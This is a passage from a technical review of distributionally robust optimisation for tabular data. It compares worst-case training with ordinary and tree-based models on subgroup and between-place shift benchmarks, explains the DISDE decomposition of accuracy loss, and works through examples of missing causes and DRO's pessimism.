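The gap between groups limits the damage from any change in their proportions. Kim and colleagues prove that if source P and target Q contain the same groups in different proportions, then

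$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\big| \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\big(R_{\max} - R_{\min}\big),$$

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest group losses and d_TV is half the sum of the absolute changes in group shares. With two groups this is an equality. Suppose a model errs on 10% of a group that makes up nine tenths of the source and on 40% of everyone else, so its overall error is 13%. In a target with equal groups the error is 25%, and the rise of 12 points is the change in share (0.4) times the gap (30 points).

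A clinical model can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some subpopulations, which may reinforce inequities in care. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes worst-case training as an attempt to address this without introducing additional harms. Avoiding those harms is important because a method can also narrow a performance gap by lowering performance where it was higher, as some methods did in TableShift.

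Group DRO needs a group label on every training row, while CVaR, chi-squared and KL DRO need none. GEORGE and Kim and colleagues' methods fall in between, since they estimate the groups by clustering. The modeller can also use labels later, on validation data, to pick the model that does best on its worst group.

### Tree ensembles and groups defined by attributes

"Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees", a chapter of Gardner's *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (2024), compares 17 methods on eight tables. Two yes-or-no attributes divide each table into four non-overlapping groups.

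| Dataset | Rows | Features | Outcome | Attributes that define the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 499,350 | 20 | High income | Race, sex |
| ACS Public Coverage | 341,487 | 19 | Public health insurance | Race, sex |
| BRFSS (health survey) | 175,745 | 28 | Diabetes | Race, sex |
| LARC (student records) | 169,032 | 26 | Risk of a poor grade | Minority status, sex |
| Adult | 48,845 | 14 | High income | Race, sex |
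| COMPAS | 7,215 | 10 | Reoffending | Race, sex |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 113 | High crime | Income level, race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 22 | Credit risk | Age, sex |

Seven of the methods are designed for robustness, and all seven train an MLP. Four of them are CVaR DRO, chi-squared DRO, group DRO, and marginal DRO, which guards against shifts in the feature distribution only. Two more, known as DORO, are outlier-resistant versions of CVaR and chi-squared DRO, developed in response to the finding that plain DRO is unstable on subgroup tasks. The seventh penalises differences in loss between groups. The other methods are four tree ensembles, three fairness methods built on boosted trees, and three ordinary baselines.

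The tree ensembles matched or beat the robust methods on every dataset, although they were trained without regard to groups. On three of the four largest tables (income, public coverage and student records), XGBoost had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than group DRO and chi-squared DRO. Only the CVaR version of DORO, on Adult, and a fairness method, on Communities and Crime, had higher worst-group accuracy than the trees. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both occurred at settings that reduced overall accuracy.

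Gardner compares the best trade-offs that each method reached over all its configurations, so DRO's poor results can't come from picking the wrong configuration, as they could have in WhyShift. However, XGBoost had more chances to find a good configuration, with about 12,000 on the income data compared with 3,250 for chi-squared DRO. The grids differed in size because chi-squared DRO takes much longer to train. Its grid took 58 GPU-days, or about 26 minutes a run, while the XGBoost grid took one day on a CPU, or about seven seconds a run.

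XGBoost was also less sensitive to its settings. Gardner discarded the configurations that did badly on every dataset, ranked the rest, and found that worst-group accuracy fell much faster down the ranking for chi-squared and group DRO than for XGBoost. A modeller who can do only a few dozen runs would therefore probably see a larger gap than the one found with the full grids.

Overall accuracy was a better guide to worst-group accuracy than CVaR, which is itself a DRO objective. When Gardner chose among chi-squared or group DRO models by lowest CVaR instead of highest overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped significantly. For XGBoost, the two rules picked models that were about equally good for the worst group. Across datasets and methods, overall accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 with worst-group accuracy.

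That correlation makes sense because the attributes that define the groups are also features. A flexible model can therefore learn a separate rule for each group, and improving the rule for one need not worsen predictions for the others. Gardner thinks the trees' good worst-group results probably follow from their overall accuracy on tabular data. He also cautions that the study, like WhyShift, cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the model type.

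### Groups that include the outcome

Many subgroup benchmarks define groups by an attribute and the outcome together, for instance women with high incomes. Two people with identical features may then belong to different groups because one earns more than the other. A model that predicts "high income" for both is right about one and wrong about the other, and changing that prediction improves accuracy for one group while reducing it for the other.

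In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods, including group DRO and CVaR, on 12 datasets, most of them with groups of this kind. They tried 16 random configurations of each method and repeated the best configuration with three random seeds. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, bears on tabular data only indirectly because it has no conventional tables. Its closest task is predicting patient deaths from clinical notes, where the smallest group makes up 4.2% of the training data, and its other medical datasets are chest X-rays. But the benchmark separates the uses of group labels more carefully than the tabular studies do.

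Yang and colleagues ran every method with group labels for both training and validation, with labels for validation only, and with no labels. Without labels, methods that need groups used the outcomes as groups. In that setting, the specialised methods improved worst-group accuracy only on datasets where one outcome is rare or where there is a spurious correlation (an attribute goes with the outcome in training but not in testing). They did not help where an attribute was rare or missing from the training data.

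The choice among trained models also had a large effect. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by over 20%. They found that choosing by accuracy on the outcome the model predicts least accurately works surprisingly well and needs no group labels. Gardner's correlation of 0.87 seems to conflict with this. Much of the difference probably comes from how the groups were defined, since a model can have high average accuracy while missing most cases of a rare outcome.

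### DRO without group labels

The main tabular evidence on groups of this second type comes from Kim and colleagues. Besides the census data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, they used five other datasets: Adult, bank marketing calls, credit card defaults, online shopping sessions and taxi rides in Mexico City. They defined the groups and scored the methods as they did on the census data. The table below gives percentages averaged over the five datasets and over the three transfers between states. TabICL, like TabPFN, is a tabular foundation model.

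| Method | Group labels | Five tables, mean group | Five tables, worst group | Transfers, mean group | Transfers, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, ERM | None | 72.1 | 44.7 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| XGBoost | None | 72.9 | 46.0 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| TabICL | None | 73.6 | 47.5 | 78.2 | 64.5 |
| TabPFN | None | 73.8 | 47.9 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| MLP, CVaR DRO | None | 69.1 | 45.6 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| MLP, chi-squared DRO | None | 70.0 | 47.8 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
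| MLP, KL DRO | None | 69.0 | 43.2 | 74.8 | 61.2 |
| GEORGE | Guessed | 72.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN, group DRO | Guessed | 79.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| TabPFN, multi-source DRO | Guessed | 79.1 | 69.3 | 79.2 | 71.9 |
| MLP, group DRO | Given | 76.5 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| TabICL, balanced context | Given | 80.0 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| TabPFN, group DRO | Given | 79.3 | 73.7 | 79.2 | 76.9 |

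CVaR, chi-squared and KL DRO did little or nothing to improve the worst group's accuracy. On the five tables, they changed it by 1.0, 3.2 and −1.5 points respectively compared with the ERM network. The standard deviation between runs averaged 3.3, 2.4 and 7.1 points, against 1.7 for ERM, so only the chi-squared gain might exceed the noise. On the taxi data, KL DRO's standard deviation was 23.7 points. On the transfers, all three methods scored slightly below ERM for the worst group, but the differences were within the usual variation between runs.

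The DRO methods more clearly lower mean group accuracy, by 2 to 4 points on both sets of tests. This is less favourable than the early results of Duchi and Namkoong. However, Kim and colleagues copied these DRO scores from an earlier benchmark by Tong and colleagues and ran the ERM network themselves, so tuning may account for some of the difference.

Kim and colleagues' own experiment with chi-squared DRO avoids that problem. They retrained the same small component of TabPFN as in their group method and varied only the radius. The second column below gives the smallest subgroup certain to lie in the set, calculated from the formula at the start of the section.

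| Chi-squared radius | Smallest share covered | Five tables, worst group | Six state runs, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average loss) | 100% | 47.3 | 65.3 |
| 0.44 | 53% | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| 2.25 | 18% | 37.8 | 59.4 |
| 16 | 3% | 37.2 | 59.6 |
| 81 | 0.6% | 37.1 | 60.1 |

Enlarging the set until it covered small groups lowered accuracy on the worst group by about ten points on the five tables. This counts against the argument that DRO fails in Puerto Rico only because Puerto Rico lies outside the set. Here the larger sets do cover the kind of group on which the model is tested, at least within the training population, and a radius of zero still works best. Kim and colleagues conclude that emphasising rows with high losses may not be enough to help a disadvantaged group.

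### What group labels add

Methods given the true groups gained a great deal. Group DRO raised an ordinary MLP's worst-group accuracy by 27 points on the five tables and by 13 on the transfers, with standard deviations of about 1.4 and 0.4 points. Mean group accuracy also rose. On the five tables, the MLP trained with group labels beat every unmodified foundation model by over 20 points on the worst group, so strong pretraining did not make up for the lack of group labels.

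It is less clear that the worst-case objective produced the gain. One baseline gives TabICL training rows balanced across the groups and does no further training. Its worst-group accuracy was 72.0% on the five tables and 76.2% on the transfers, about the same as group DRO on the MLP. Group DRO had a modest lead only in the runs within a single state (78.0% against 76.1%). Using group labels does not always help, either. When the baseline instead used them to select rows whose attribute is hard to predict, worst-group accuracy on the five tables fell to 40.7%, well below unmodified TabICL.

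Kim and colleagues also used different criteria to select the final networks, validation accuracy for ERM and accuracy on the worst true group for group DRO. Given what Yang and colleagues found about selection, part of the 27 points may come from this difference.

On the five tables, TabPFN with group DRO did nearly as well with guessed groups (72.6%) as with true ones (73.7%), a difference about the size of the spread between runs. In the state transfers, the guessed version fell 8.6 points short of the true one. It still beat unmodified TabPFN by more than the noise between runs, as did the multi-source version (the standard deviations are about half a point and one point). But the 5.4-point loss on the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan also exceeds the noise. Running three seeds does not measure how much the results would vary with a different choice of states.

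With true group labels, that loss becomes a gain of 4.5 points. Kim and colleagues therefore suspect that the guessed groups did not match the ones used for testing. This refines the earlier explanation, which was based on the balance of outcomes in Massachusetts. Where there is less to correct, a poor guess at the groups can do more harm than good. With true labels, the gain within Massachusetts is 2.3 points, compared with 16.5 in Arizona.

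The results also depend heavily on how the groups are guessed. On every dataset, two clusters per outcome scored best on a standard measure of cluster quality. When Kim and colleagues used eight instead, the worst-group accuracy of their group method fell from 72.6% to 61.4% on the five tables, though it held steady on the state data. GEORGE's fell from 63.8% to 44.5%, no better than an ERM network's. On the taxi data, GEORGE scored 52.8% with one common clustering algorithm and 72.0% with another.

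### How much of the gain is a rebalancing of outcomes

As on the census data, most of these gains could come from predicting the rare outcome more often. About 15% of the shopping sessions end in a purchase. Suppose one model correctly classifies 60% of purchases and 98% of other sessions. In 1,000 sessions, it identifies 90 of the 150 purchases, raises 17 false alarms and is right 92.3% of the time. Suppose a second model correctly classifies 84% of purchases and 88% of other sessions. It identifies 126 purchases but raises 102 false alarms, and its accuracy is 87.4%. The second model is 24 points more accurate on purchases, the worse-served outcome, but its overall accuracy is five points lower, and only 55% of the purchases it predicts are real, compared with 84% for the first. Group DRO with guessed groups produced a similar gain for TabPFN on the shopping data, raising worst-group accuracy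 from 58.3% to 81.7%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision in their benchmark.

If rebalancing the two outcomes explains the whole gain, simpler ways of rebalancing should do as well. Kim and colleagues tested one by fine-tuning TabPFN with extra weight on the rarer outcome. It reached only 48.4% on the worst group, against 48.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, which counts against the explanation. But they kept the settings of ordinary fine-tuning for this version, whereas they chose the DRO version's stopping point by its accuracy on the worst guessed group. Two missing tests would each show how much the groups contribute beyond the outcomes. One would lower TabPFN's cut-off for predicting the rarer outcome until both outcomes are equally well served, which none of the 30 baselines does. The other would use one cluster per outcome,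 since the existing clustering tests start at two.

A simulation in the same paper suggests that the guessed groups help even when there is no imbalance of outcomes to correct. Kim and colleagues made both outcomes equally common but let an irrelevant attribute agree with the outcome in 90% of the training rows. On test data without that link, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% over the four groups but was about 31% on the worst. For a typical member of a minority group, TabPFN gave 23% of its attention to training rows from the same group. Group DRO with guessed groups raised that share to 56% and reduced the loss of accuracy. However, the simulation suits the method because one of its two features reveals the attribute, so clustering can recover the groups from it.

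## The view that real shifts change how outcomes depend on features

Namkoong and several co-authors, including those who built WhyShift, attribute the weak results between places to the data rather than the training objective. Tables leave out many causes of the outcome. When those causes differ between two places, people with the same recorded features have different outcomes, and the source data may lack the information needed for a good model of the target. Changing the radius or the divergence does not add that information.

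### Causes missing from the table

In the invented example from the first section, 70% of managers earn over 50,000 dollars in California and 40% in Puerto Rico. Suppose the whole difference comes from fluency in English, which the table does not record. In both places 75% of fluent managers and 25% of the others have a high income, but 90% of the Californian managers are fluent, compared with 30% of the Puerto Rican ones. With C for the missing column,

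$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \sum_{c} P(Y=1 \mid X, C=c)\; P(C=c \mid X).$$

For California this gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and for Puerto Rico 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40. Income depends on occupation and fluency in the same way in both places. The table still shows a Y|X-shift, because the share of managers who are fluent differs between the two places and the table doesn't record fluency.

| Rule for managers | Errors in California | Errors in Puerto Rico |
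|---|---|---|
| Predict a high income for all | 30% | 60% |
| Predict a low income for all | 70% | 40% |
| Predict a high income for the fluent only | 25% | 25% |

A model can use the third rule only if its data include a fluency column. Otherwise it has to treat all managers alike, and the better prediction for one place is wrong for most managers in the other. Liu and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off, in which a model may have to do worse on one target to do well on another. An X-shift doesn't create this conflict. If Puerto Rico differed only in having fewer managers, the best prediction for each manager would be the same in both places, and a sufficiently flexible model could serve both.

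Liu and colleagues expect the problem to be more common in tables than in images. People label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of what determines the label. A health record contains much less of what determines whether somebody falls ill. It often omits lifestyle and social circumstances, which vary from place to place. Measurement errors and changes in people's behaviour can also produce Y|X-shift.

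### How DISDE splits a loss of accuracy

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). This method splits the rise in a trained model's average loss from source P to target Q into the contributions of each kind of shift.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on people in the source with features x, and R_Q(x) the same average in the target. Since the features and the model are the same, any difference between the two must come from the outcomes. But the comparison makes sense only for features that occur in both places. If nobody in the source has features x, R_P(x) has no meaning. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two on a shared feature distribution S, with density

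$$s(x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where p and q are the feature densities in source and target. This density is high where both p and q are high, and low where either is low. The rise in loss then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{X-shift, source to shared}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{Y\mid X\text{-shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{X-shift, shared to target}}.$$

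The first part is large if the people the model does badly on in the source are more common in the target. The last part is large if the model does badly on people who are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

The shared distribution describes no real population, so there are no rows to draw from it. DISDE approximates it by reweighting the rows of both tables:

1. Pool the feature rows from source and target, and train a classifier to predict which of the two each row came from. Call its predicted probability of "target" π(x), and let α be the target's share of the pooled rows.
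2. Weight each source row in proportion to π/((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)), and each target row in proportion to (1 − π)/((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)). The common denominator corrects for tables of unequal size.
3. Compute the model's average loss on the source rows, first without weights and then with them. Do the same for the target rows.
4. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three parts.

Source rows thus get a high weight if they could easily pass for target rows, and the reverse holds for the target.

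To continue the example, suppose that each place has only clerks and managers, and that the two tables are the same size. Clerks make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. The model errs on 10% of clerks in both places, but on 30% of managers in the source and 60% in the target. The classifier gives a clerk a 20% probability of coming from the target and a manager an 80% probability. With the resulting weights, each table becomes half clerks and half managers. The average errors are 14% (source), 20% (source, reweighted), 35% (target, reweighted) and 50% (target). Of the 36-point increase in error, DISDE assigns 15 points to the Y|X-shift and 6 + 15 = 21 to the X-shift.

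The split depends on which mix of people is used. The change among managers would account for 6 points with the source's mix and 24 with the target's. Cai and colleagues tried other formulas for the shared distribution and report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice. Still, when two places have very different populations, a statement such as "most of the loss is Y|X-shift" depends partly on the mix chosen.

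Cai and colleagues checked the method on 2018 census data, using shifts they constructed. The task was to predict whether a person has a job. The three middle columns of the table below give the points of accuracy that DISDE assigned to each part.

| Constructed shift | X-shift, source to shared | Changed outcomes | X-shift, shared to target | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education column removed | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Restore the column | 61% → 70% |
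| People up to 25 only → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Add data from all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the source | 69% → 80% |

DISDE identified the right kind of shift each time, and a remedy suited to that kind raised accuracy. However, the estimates are not very precise; the 6.3 points in the first row have a standard error of about one point.

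The method needs labelled rows from the target, though fewer than training a new model there would take. The feature distributions of the two tables must also overlap. If a column identifies the state, for example, the classifier separates the tables perfectly and no shared distribution exists. The classifier's probabilities must be accurate because they determine the weights. Finally, the loss measure must be an average over rows, which rules out macro-F1 and worst-group accuracy.

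A DISDE decomposition also describes only one model with one set of features. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, using each network's internal features as X. One network was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart. The total losses were nearly equal, at 7.4 and 7.0 points. In the DISDE decomposition, essentially all of the first network's loss was attributed to X-shift, while 5.3 points of the second network's loss were attributed to Y|X-shift. So a method can reduce the loss from one kind of shift and gain almost nothing overall, because the loss from the other kind grows.

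### How common Y|X-shift is in the benchmark

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to the best XGBoost model for each source–target pair in WhyShift. In their introduction, they attribute the loss "primarily" to Y|X-shift in 80% of the pairs that lost over 8 points of accuracy, without giving a threshold for "primarily". They later report that Y|X-shift accounts for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs. The figure falls to 70.2% when the threshold is 60% of the loss.

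The number of pairs behind these percentages is also unclear. The main text says that 169 pairs lost over 8 points, but the appendix gives 169 as the total number of pairs in the main settings. The arithmetic supports the appendix, since no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2% or 70.2%. The smallest group that fits both percentages is 47 pairs, with 41 above the first threshold and 33 above the second.

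The appendix also has counts for all 22 settings, this time for pairs that lost over 5 points. Grouped by type of shift, they look like this:

| Task and type of shift | Pairs tested | Lost over 5 points | Over half due to changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 200 | 69 | 67 |
| Change of address, between states | 200 | 99 | 84 |
| Public insurance, between states | 200 | 115 | 104 |
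| Taxi rides, between cities | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Severity of accidents, between states | 39 | 25 | 12 |
| Public insurance, between years | 6 | 4 | 0 |

(The accident row leaves out California as a source, because the appendix counts 31 pairs for it when only 13 targets exist.)

For census data from different states, Y|X-shift dominates in 255 of 283 pairs (90%). But X-shift dominates in all of the few comparisons between years, and the accident data are evenly divided. The August 2025 revision of the same study, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), again finds that Y|X-shift is the most prevalent kind.

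The accident table has 47 features, far more than any of the others. If missing columns cause Y|X-shift, a wide table should show less of it, so this result fits the argument. But the method could also produce this result, because extra columns make it easier to tell source from target. The shared distribution then covers a smaller part of both populations, so DISDE can assign more of the loss to X-shift. Removing columns from the accident table a few at a time could separate the two explanations.

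### When another model would have done better

A Y|X-shift can lower accuracy even when the source model is still the best one available. Suppose that in a third place 55% of managers have a high income. The Californian rule, "high for all", is wrong for 45% of them, 15 points more than in California. The managers' recorded features are the same, so DISDE attributes all 15 points to Y|X-shift. But "high for all" is still the best rule for the third place given those features, so neither DRO nor retraining on local data could improve on it without a new column.

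Relative regret, defined earlier, distinguishes these cases because it compares the source model's error with that of the best local model. For the third place, the regret is 45/45 − 1, or zero. In the invented Puerto Rico, the Californian rule is wrong for 60% of managers and the best local rule for 40%, so the regret is 60/40 − 1, or 50%.

Liu and colleagues report figures that give a lower limit on the regret for the real Puerto Rico. The Californian XGBoost model errs on over 28% of people there, while predicting a low income for everybody errs on only 10.6%. XGBoost can represent that rule, so the regret is at least 28/10.6 − 1, or about 160%. The shift therefore leaves room for a better training method to reduce error. However, much of that gain requires only knowing that incomes in Puerto Rico are generally lower, which cannot be learned from Californian records.

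The prevalence figures count shifts that leave the source model best together with shifts under which a different model would do better. It would be more relevant to DRO to count pairs by regret, meaning how much worse the source model does on the target than the best model of its type. DRO changes only how a model is trained, so it cannot reduce errors that every model of its type would make.

### Accuracy in the source as a guide to the target

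In image recognition, researchers have often found a strong linear relationship between models' accuracy on the source and their accuracy on a shifted target, which they call "accuracy on the line". There is reason to expect this under a pure X-shift because the best prediction for each person is the same in both places, so a model that gets closer to it in the source usually does so in the target too. This reasoning fails under a Y|X-shift, where fitting Californian managers more closely can mean fitting Puerto Rican ones worse.

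The two clearest cases in WhyShift are consistent with this. The R² between source and target accuracy is only 0.191 for the shift from California to Puerto Rico, where DISDE attributes 89% of the loss to Y|X-shift. It is 0.841 for the shift from younger to older Californians, where the Y|X share is zero. The other pair with mainly X-shift, New York State in 2010 and 2017, has an R² of 0.749.

The relationship is weaker among the five pairs where Y|X-shift dominates, but the Y|X share of the loss does not predict how weak it is. New York City to Bogotá has the largest share (100%) but the best fit of the five (0.511), while California to Oregon has the smallest share (60%) and the worst fit (0.038).

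*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy, which seems to be evidence against this view. Its square, about 0.66, lies between the weak and strong fits in WhyShift. Pooling easy and hard tasks also raises the TableShift figure, as explained earlier.

The other TableShift result is that source accuracy and the change in the share of positive outcomes together explain 99% of the variance. This is compatible with the argument about missing causes. The share can change because the features change or because outcomes change for people with the same features. Liu and colleagues note that Californians and Puerto Ricans have similar demographic features but very different incomes, so in their example the change in the share is largely a Y|X-shift. Moreover, a modeller who knew the change in the share would already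 know something about outcomes in the target.

### Adding a column or target records

If a missing column causes the loss, adding it should help more than changing the objective. Liu and colleagues tested this on the California and Puerto Rico pair. To find the people whose outcomes had changed most, they first fitted one model to Californian outcomes and another to Puerto Rican outcomes, both weighted towards the shared distribution. They then trained a shallow decision tree to find where the models' predictions differed most. For XGBoost, the tree picked out graduates working roughly full-time in occupations such as management, finance, law and education.

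These jobs usually require good communication, and Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added a column for English proficiency from the census survey. As mentioned at the start, this cut the accuracy loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy barely changed in California but rose by about eight points in Puerto Rico, to 79.7%. Target accuracy improved for all 22 methods in the benchmark, including DRO. With the new column, the difference in language becomes an X-shift, which a single model can handle if income depends on language the same way in both places.

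The same column made no significant difference for the shift from California to South Dakota. The argument implies this result, since each target has its own missing causes, but a modeller therefore needs some knowledge of the target to pick the right column. For Puerto Rico, that knowledge came from labelled records and a well-known fact about the island.

The repair is also less complete than the 2.1 points suggest. The improved model is 79.7% accurate in Puerto Rico, still about ten points below what predicting a low income for everybody would achieve, so its relative regret is still at least 90%. The column may also help merely by making the model predict low incomes more often, rather than for the intended reason. If Californians with limited English tend to earn less, a model with the column will predict low incomes for many Puerto Ricans, and almost any shift towards low predictions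 raises accuracy there. Comparing the share of high-earning Puerto Ricans that the model identifies with and without the column would show how much of the gain comes from distinguishing high earners from low earners.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding target records to the training data. They trained five ordinary models on 20,000 Californians, then added 250 Puerto Ricans, either chosen at random or taken from the group that the decision tree had identified. Adding people from that group gave better accuracy in Puerto Rico, as it did in tests with 100, 200 and 300 records. They present the results as bar charts without giving the numbers, and call the exercise a heuristic illustration.

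Even 300 records would be under 2% of the training data, so an improvement from so few suggests that they contain information that is hard to get from Californian records. The comparison between the two ways of choosing the records is less fair than it looks, because finding the group requires labelled records from the target states. Liu and colleagues had a sample of 4,000, and a modeller with that many labels could train on them directly.

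### Language-model embeddings and a few target labels

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, followed up the idea of bringing in outside information. They wrote each census record as text, in phrases of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and used a language model to convert it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A small neural network then predicted the outcome from the embedding. Zeng and colleagues hoped that what the language model had learned from a great deal of text about occupations, places and education would partly make up for missing columns.

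The study compared 22 methods, including tree ensembles and five forms of DRO on the ordinary columns. It tested them on the income, change-of-address and public-insurance tasks, using every ordered pair of 51 states and territories, for 7,650 pairs in all. Its main measure is the percentage of pairs each method won, counting only pairs where the best method beat the second best by over one percentage point.

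| Task | Embeddings, trained on the source | Embeddings, fine-tuned on 32 target records |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Zeng and colleagues used 32 labelled target records to choose the settings for the first column, so those results also rely on some target information. The fine-tuned version used another 32 for training. To check that the benefit came from more than the extra labels, they also compared using all 64 to choose settings with splitting them equally between choosing settings and training. The split did significantly better for change of address and public insurance.

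On the insurance task, fine-tuning added an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points across the worst 500. The gain was larger where DISDE found a stronger Y|X-shift, as one would expect if target labels supply information that the source lacks. Adding Wikipedia text about each state's economy raised the F1 score on the same task by a further 1.4 points on average.

This is good evidence that a few target labels help, but weaker evidence about why embeddings help. On income, the embeddings were already ahead in 85% of the decisive pairs before any fine-tuning, so most of that lead must come from the embeddings, the network or the choice of settings. Zeng and colleagues gave the tree ensembles only the ordinary columns, because such models train slowly on thousands of inputs, so the comparison changes both the features and the model type. The measure also ignores close pairs,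 so a method could win 86% of the decisive pairs and still make little difference on most of the 2,550 pairs.

### Does this explain DRO's results?

An obvious objection is that Liu and colleagues looked for Y|X-shift where they were most likely to find it. The 87.2% covers only pairs with large losses, and they picked the seven pairs in the main comparison to show a wide range of Y|X-shifts. Of the 600 state-to-state census pairs, 317 lost no more than 5 points. If Y|X-shifts do more damage than X-shifts, selecting large losses will make Y|X-shifts look more common than they are. The pairs are also not independent, since each source appears with up to 50 targets.

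The objection weakens the claim that most real shifts are Y|X-shifts. It matters less for DRO, which is meant for cases where ordinary training performs much worse after the shift, and Y|X-shift dominates in those cases when the shift is between states. A more serious limit is that the census tables have few features. The income task has nine, and a bank or hospital that records hundreds may be missing fewer causes of the outcome.

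Another objection is that DRO already allows for Y|X-shift. As the first section showed, an f-divergence set can include a reweighting of the Californian managers that matches the Puerto Rican ones. Namkoong and his co-authors accept this. Liu and colleagues list DRO among the methods for Y|X-shift, and Cai and colleagues note that most work on DRO concerns joint shifts in features and outcomes.

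But a set that contains the target doesn't tell the model which member of the set is the target. This is a problem even for a set of exactly two distributions, the managers of California and those of Puerto Rico. With the usual logarithmic loss, the lowest worst-case loss comes from giving every manager a 50% chance of a high income, which is correct in neither place. If the modeller knew that Puerto Rico was the target, the errors there would fall from 60% to 40%, and with the fluency column they would fall to 25%. So a well-aimed set can help under a Y|X-shift, but aiming it takes the same kind of knowledge about the target that would also allow other remedies. (Sets built around the wrong distributions are the subject of the next section.)

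The benchmark results raise a harder problem for this view. If Y|X-shift were the main reason DRO does poorly, DRO should do relatively well where X-shift dominates. In the WhyShift comparison, it kept up with the other methods on two of the five pairs with mainly Y|X-shift (Hawaii and Bogotá) and on one of the two with mainly X-shift. Seven pairs are too few to settle the question, but they don't show the expected pattern. Missing causes hurt every method in Puerto Rico, including ordinary training, so they don't by themselves explain why DRO does worse than an ordinary model there. They also don't explain why CVaR, chi-squared and KL DRO gained so little for the worst-served groups within a single population, where the training and test data came from the same distribution.

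## The view that worst-case training is too pessimistic

Missing causes explain only part of DRO's poor record, and a common explanation for the rest is that DRO is too pessimistic. The worst-case distribution may be so much worse than any the model is used on that training for it does more harm than good, even when the target distribution lies inside the ambiguity set.

### A worked example

Take an invented population of two equal groups, A and B, in which group membership is the only recorded feature. The outcome occurs for 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The loss is the log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. ERM does best by predicting the two observed rates, and its average loss on the source is

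$$\tfrac12\,(-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2)+\tfrac12\,(-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4)=\tfrac12\,(0.500+0.673)=0.587.$$

With CVaR at α = 0.5, the opponent doubles the weight of the rows with the highest losses until they fill the whole distribution:

| Rows | Share of source | Loss under ERM | Share of ERM's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, outcome | 40% | 0.223 | 0% |
| Group A, no outcome | 10% | 1.609 | 20% |
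| Group B, outcome | 30% | 0.511 | 40% |
| Group B, no outcome | 20% | 0.916 | 40% |

The worst-case loss of the ERM model is therefore 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.4 × 0.511 = 0.893.

DRO predicts 0.5 for everyone, so every row has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and reweighting doesn't change the average. No other model has a worst case this low. Suppose the opponent keeps everyone without the outcome (30% of the population) and, in each group, an equal number of people with it. These people make up 60% of the population, so their weights rise by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is within the limit of 2. The outcome then has a probability of 0.5 in both groups, and any prediction other than 0.5 has an average loss above 0.693.

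Now suppose that in the real target, group B's rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 and nothing else has changed. This target is in the set, since it takes multipliers of only 2/3 and 1.5 on group B's rows. The ERM model is badly wrong about group B, where its loss is 0.4 × 0.511 + 0.6 × 0.916 = 0.754. But it is still right about group A, and its average loss is (0.500 + 0.754)/2 = 0.627.

| Distribution | ERM | DRO |
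|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.587 | 0.693 |
| Group B's rate falls to 0.4 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Group B's rate falls to 0.2 | 0.668 | 0.693 |
| ERM's worst case | 0.893 | 0.693 |

With equal groups, the lowest rate the set allows in group B is 0.2, and ERM has the lower loss even there. DRO does better only on targets where group A's rate also falls, and in ERM's worst case that rate falls from 0.8 to zero. DRO can therefore have the higher loss even when the set contains the target. Its guarantee holds, because its loss never exceeds 0.693, but it protects against a change that few real populations would undergo.

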